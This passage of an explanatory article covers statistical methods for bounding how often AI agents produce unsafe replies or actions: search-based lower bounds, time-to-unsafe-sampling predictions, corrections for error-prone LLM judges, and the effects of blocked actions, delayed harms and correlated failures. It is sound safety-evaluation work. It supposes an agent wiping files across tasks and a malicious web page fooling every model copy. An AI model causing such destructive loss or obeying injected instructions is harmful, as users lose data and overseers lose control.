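The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 8,300 clean cases, compared with 29,956 in the table. If she had started only 50% sure, she would have needed about 32,700, so a weak belief would not have reduced the number of cases she needed. Clean cases also cannot make her any surer of the original figure of 1 in 100,000, because in the worst case the true risk is just above or just below it.

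For ordinary software, the initial 90% can be based on a record of use elsewhere, analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. If the agent is a language model, its operator has little to substitute for the code analysis, and the record of use may come from an earlier version.

Another answer is to limit exposure while the evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small early deployment supplies the evidence for a larger one. This suits harms that a company can survive a few times, but it offers no protection against a harm that must not happen even once.

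### Searching for harmful replies

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for rare harms instead of waiting for them to turn up. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that, for a certain request, an agent has a 2% chance of starting with a delete command and then a 0.5% chance of naming the shared directory. The chance of this harmful reply is 0.01%, so the agent's total risk on that request is at least 0.01%, whatever its other replies are.

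The method explores the tree of possible replies and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. It tries likely branches first, and favours those where the model's internal activity resembles its activity in known harmful replies. Once the beginning of a reply counts as harmful, so does every continuation, so the method adds the probability of the whole branch. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. A badly guided search finds less harm and makes the bound looser, but the bound always holds, whereas a bound from sampling can fail with probability up to δ.

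In one experiment, the researchers gave a small Llama model a request for help with a crime and allowed random sampling and the search 1,000 tokens each. Random sampling produced no harmful reply, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 10%, which corresponds to only about 35 clean replies. The search proved that the risk was at least 1.34 in a million. At that rate, an operator using sampling alone would need about 750,000 replies on average to see one harmful one.

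If the risk budget for this request is one in a million, the model exceeds it, because the search shows that the true risk is at least 1.34 in a million. The search can't settle whether the model meets a budget of 1%, because the true risk could be anywhere from 1.34 in a million to about 10%. A lower bound covers only the branches that the search has explored. The search might therefore give the same bound for two models that share one harmful branch, even if one is harmless everywhere else and the other does harm in half of its remaining replies. If the search finds no harm, the lower bound is zero, which is true of every model.

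In principle, the same sums could show that a model's risk is low. If the probabilities of replies known to be harmless add up to 99%, the risk of a harmful reply is at most 1%. But to show that the risk is at most one in a million, they would have to add up to 99.9999%, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. This might work for an agent that chooses among a few short commands, but it is unlikely to work for one that reasons at length first.

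Even as a way to show that a model is unsafe, the method has limits. It needs the model's token probabilities, and each bound applies to one exact prompt. It also depends on the harm label being correct. In several of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a list, so a warning that mentioned the word would have counted too.

### How many tries until an unsafe reply

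In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many times a model can answer a given prompt before its first unsafe reply. For each prompt they calculate a number L such that, for 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe reply should come no earlier than the L-th reply. An operator could use L to limit how many times an agent may retry the same request.

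Testers stop after a certain number of replies. If all 500 replies to a prompt were safe, they know only that the first unsafe one comes later. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and call such observations censored. Before seeing any replies, Davidov and colleagues decide at random, with known probabilities, whether to draw as many replies to each prompt as the prediction requires or none. A selected prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to represent similar prompts that they skipped.

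They tested this on about 99,000 sentence openings, with roughly 30 million replies from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The calibrated bounds stayed close to the 90% target at every sampling budget. A simpler way to allocate the replies gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The method allows each reply to depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps refining a request, but the prompts themselves must be i.i.d. The 90% is also an average over prompts. It would hold even if one prompt in ten produced an unsafe reply at the first attempt, so it can't support a budget of 1%. A stricter target would need far more data, because the theorem subtracts a margin for sampling error. With the roughly 20,000 prompts in the calibration set and δ = 0.05, that margin is at least 3.2 percentage points. The 30 million replies were labelled by a toxicity classifier rather than by people,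 and the guarantee treats those labels as correct.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Only another model can label millions of actions at a reasonable cost, but its errors can outnumber the harms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 0.5% are unsafe, and the judge misses 20% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The judge would miss about 100 of the 500 unsafe actions and wrongly flag about 995 safe ones.

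| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Safe | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| All | 1,395 | 98,605 | 100,000 |

The apparent rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, even though the judge has missed 100 unsafe actions. If the operator has people check every flag, they will confirm 400 and discard 995. Her estimate then falls to 0.4%, which is too low. Even a perfectly safe agent would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 actions without a false flag.

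In general,

apparent rate = F + (D − F) × true rate,

where D is the share of unsafe actions that the judge detects and F is the share of safe actions that it flags. The operator can solve this for the true rate, but the answer is very sensitive to F. If she thought that the judge flagged 0.8% of safe actions instead of 1%, she would put the true rate at 0.75%. If she thought it was 1.2%, she would get 0.25%.

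Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test. People label a small random sample, which the judge labels as well, and the operator estimates D and F from the comparison. For a budget α, she works out the apparent rate a = F + (D − F)α that an agent exactly at its budget would show. She certifies the agent only if the judge's apparent rate on a much larger set is below a by at least

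1.645 × √( a(1 − a)/N + α²D(1 − D)/n₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/n₀ ),

where N is the number of actions that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe actions in the human sample. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false certificate.

The researchers ran simulations with a budget of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and also tested the method on collections of toxic and harmful text. The rate of false certificates stayed at about the intended 5%. With a good judge, the test certified acceptable models considerably more often than a test using only human labels.

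For rare harms, using a judge can make it harder to certify a safe agent. With the judge from the example, a budget of 1%, 100,000 judge labels and 2,000 human labels, an agent at its budget would show an apparent rate of 1.79%. The margin is about 0.42 points, so the operator needs an apparent rate below 1.37%. She sees 1.395% and can't certify the agent. If she ignores the judge, her 2,000 human labels contain about 10 unsafe actions, which gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.85%, below the 1% budget. Feng, Shen and colleagues give a condition for when a judge helps, and this judge fails it here. The same judge would meet the condition if the true rate were 20% and the budget 25%.

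The proof also relies on normal approximations, which the researchers say may lose precision when failures are rare. If 0.5% of actions are unsafe, a sample of 100 human-labeled actions has a 61% chance of containing no unsafe ones, so the operator often couldn't estimate D at all.

A judge could instead pass its doubtful cases to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set how uncertain a judge can be before it stops deciding, which gives a high-probability limit on the judge's error rate in the cases it does decide. The method checks whether answers are correct, where errors are fairly common. With rare harms, if 0.5% of actions are unsafe, a judge could call every action safe and still meet a 1% error limit. The operator would need a separate limit on the share of unsafe actions that the judge misses.

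### Blocked actions and late discoveries

Some actions, such as those blocked before they run, never get a reliable label. Suppose an operator releases 9,500 of 10,000 actions, 20 of which prove unsafe, and blocks the other 500. The share of unsafe proposals is 0.2% if every blocked action was harmless and 5.2% if every one was dangerous. The operator can bound the harm from released actions without knowing how many blocked actions were dangerous, but she needs to know this if she wants to loosen the cut-off or check whether her reviewers block the right actions.

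Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes the same gap for a car's safety monitor. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers can replay the recorded situation in a simulator without the braking, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts other drivers. An AI agent's operator can test a blocked deletion by running it on a copy of the machine, but can't easily test a blocked email, because its harm depends on how the recipient would have reacted.

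The paper also warns against records that give only the number of errors. A log might show that a monitor was wrong four times in 50,000 decisions, without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors working from such totals can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

With delayed harms, an early count comes out too low. Suppose an operator reviews 30,000 actions after a month and finds no harm, which would ordinarily give a bound of 0.01%. If only 40% of harms come to light within a month, the bound should be

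3 / (30,000 × 0.4) = 0.025%.

She can estimate the 40% from older actions, as long as harms still surface at the same pace. But she can't use older records to count harms that nobody discovered. The correction also fails if the harm stops people from reporting it, for example when customers who lost data close their accounts without explaining why.

### Harm that no single action causes

The formulas so far treat each action as a separate draw with its own label, but some harms result from several actions together. For example, an agent might delete an old backup while the original files still exist, then a week later wipe the disk that holds the originals, which its notes still list as backed up. A reviewer who saw either action alone could reasonably label it safe. The files are lost only because the agent did both, so the operator has to label whole tasks, or even several tasks that involve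 the same files.

Actions in the same task also tend to go wrong together, because one misunderstanding or malicious instruction can affect them all. If 30,000 clean actions come from 300 tasks of 100 actions each, and the actions in each task are either all sound or all faulty, the operator has only 300 independent cases, and her bound is 1% rather than 0.01%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between actions in the same task divides the effective number of cases by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or about 11, according to a common rule of thumb. That leaves her with about 2,750 cases. Salako and Muhammad (2025) also report that small departures from independence can significantly change what an assessor may claim.

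*AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that work with files and tools, takes this into account in its error margins. It derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. To see how much the results could vary by chance, the researchers redraw the tasks at random 5,000 times, keeping all the cases from each task together. If the 76 tasks were a random sample of real work and an agent did no harm in any of them, the zero-failure bound on the share of harmful tasks would be 3.9%, however many cases the researchers had derived from each task.

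The outcomes of separate tasks can also be linked. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a malicious web page that fools one copy may fool every copy that reads it. Even 30,000 tasks completed without harm may therefore not count as 30,000 independent cases.
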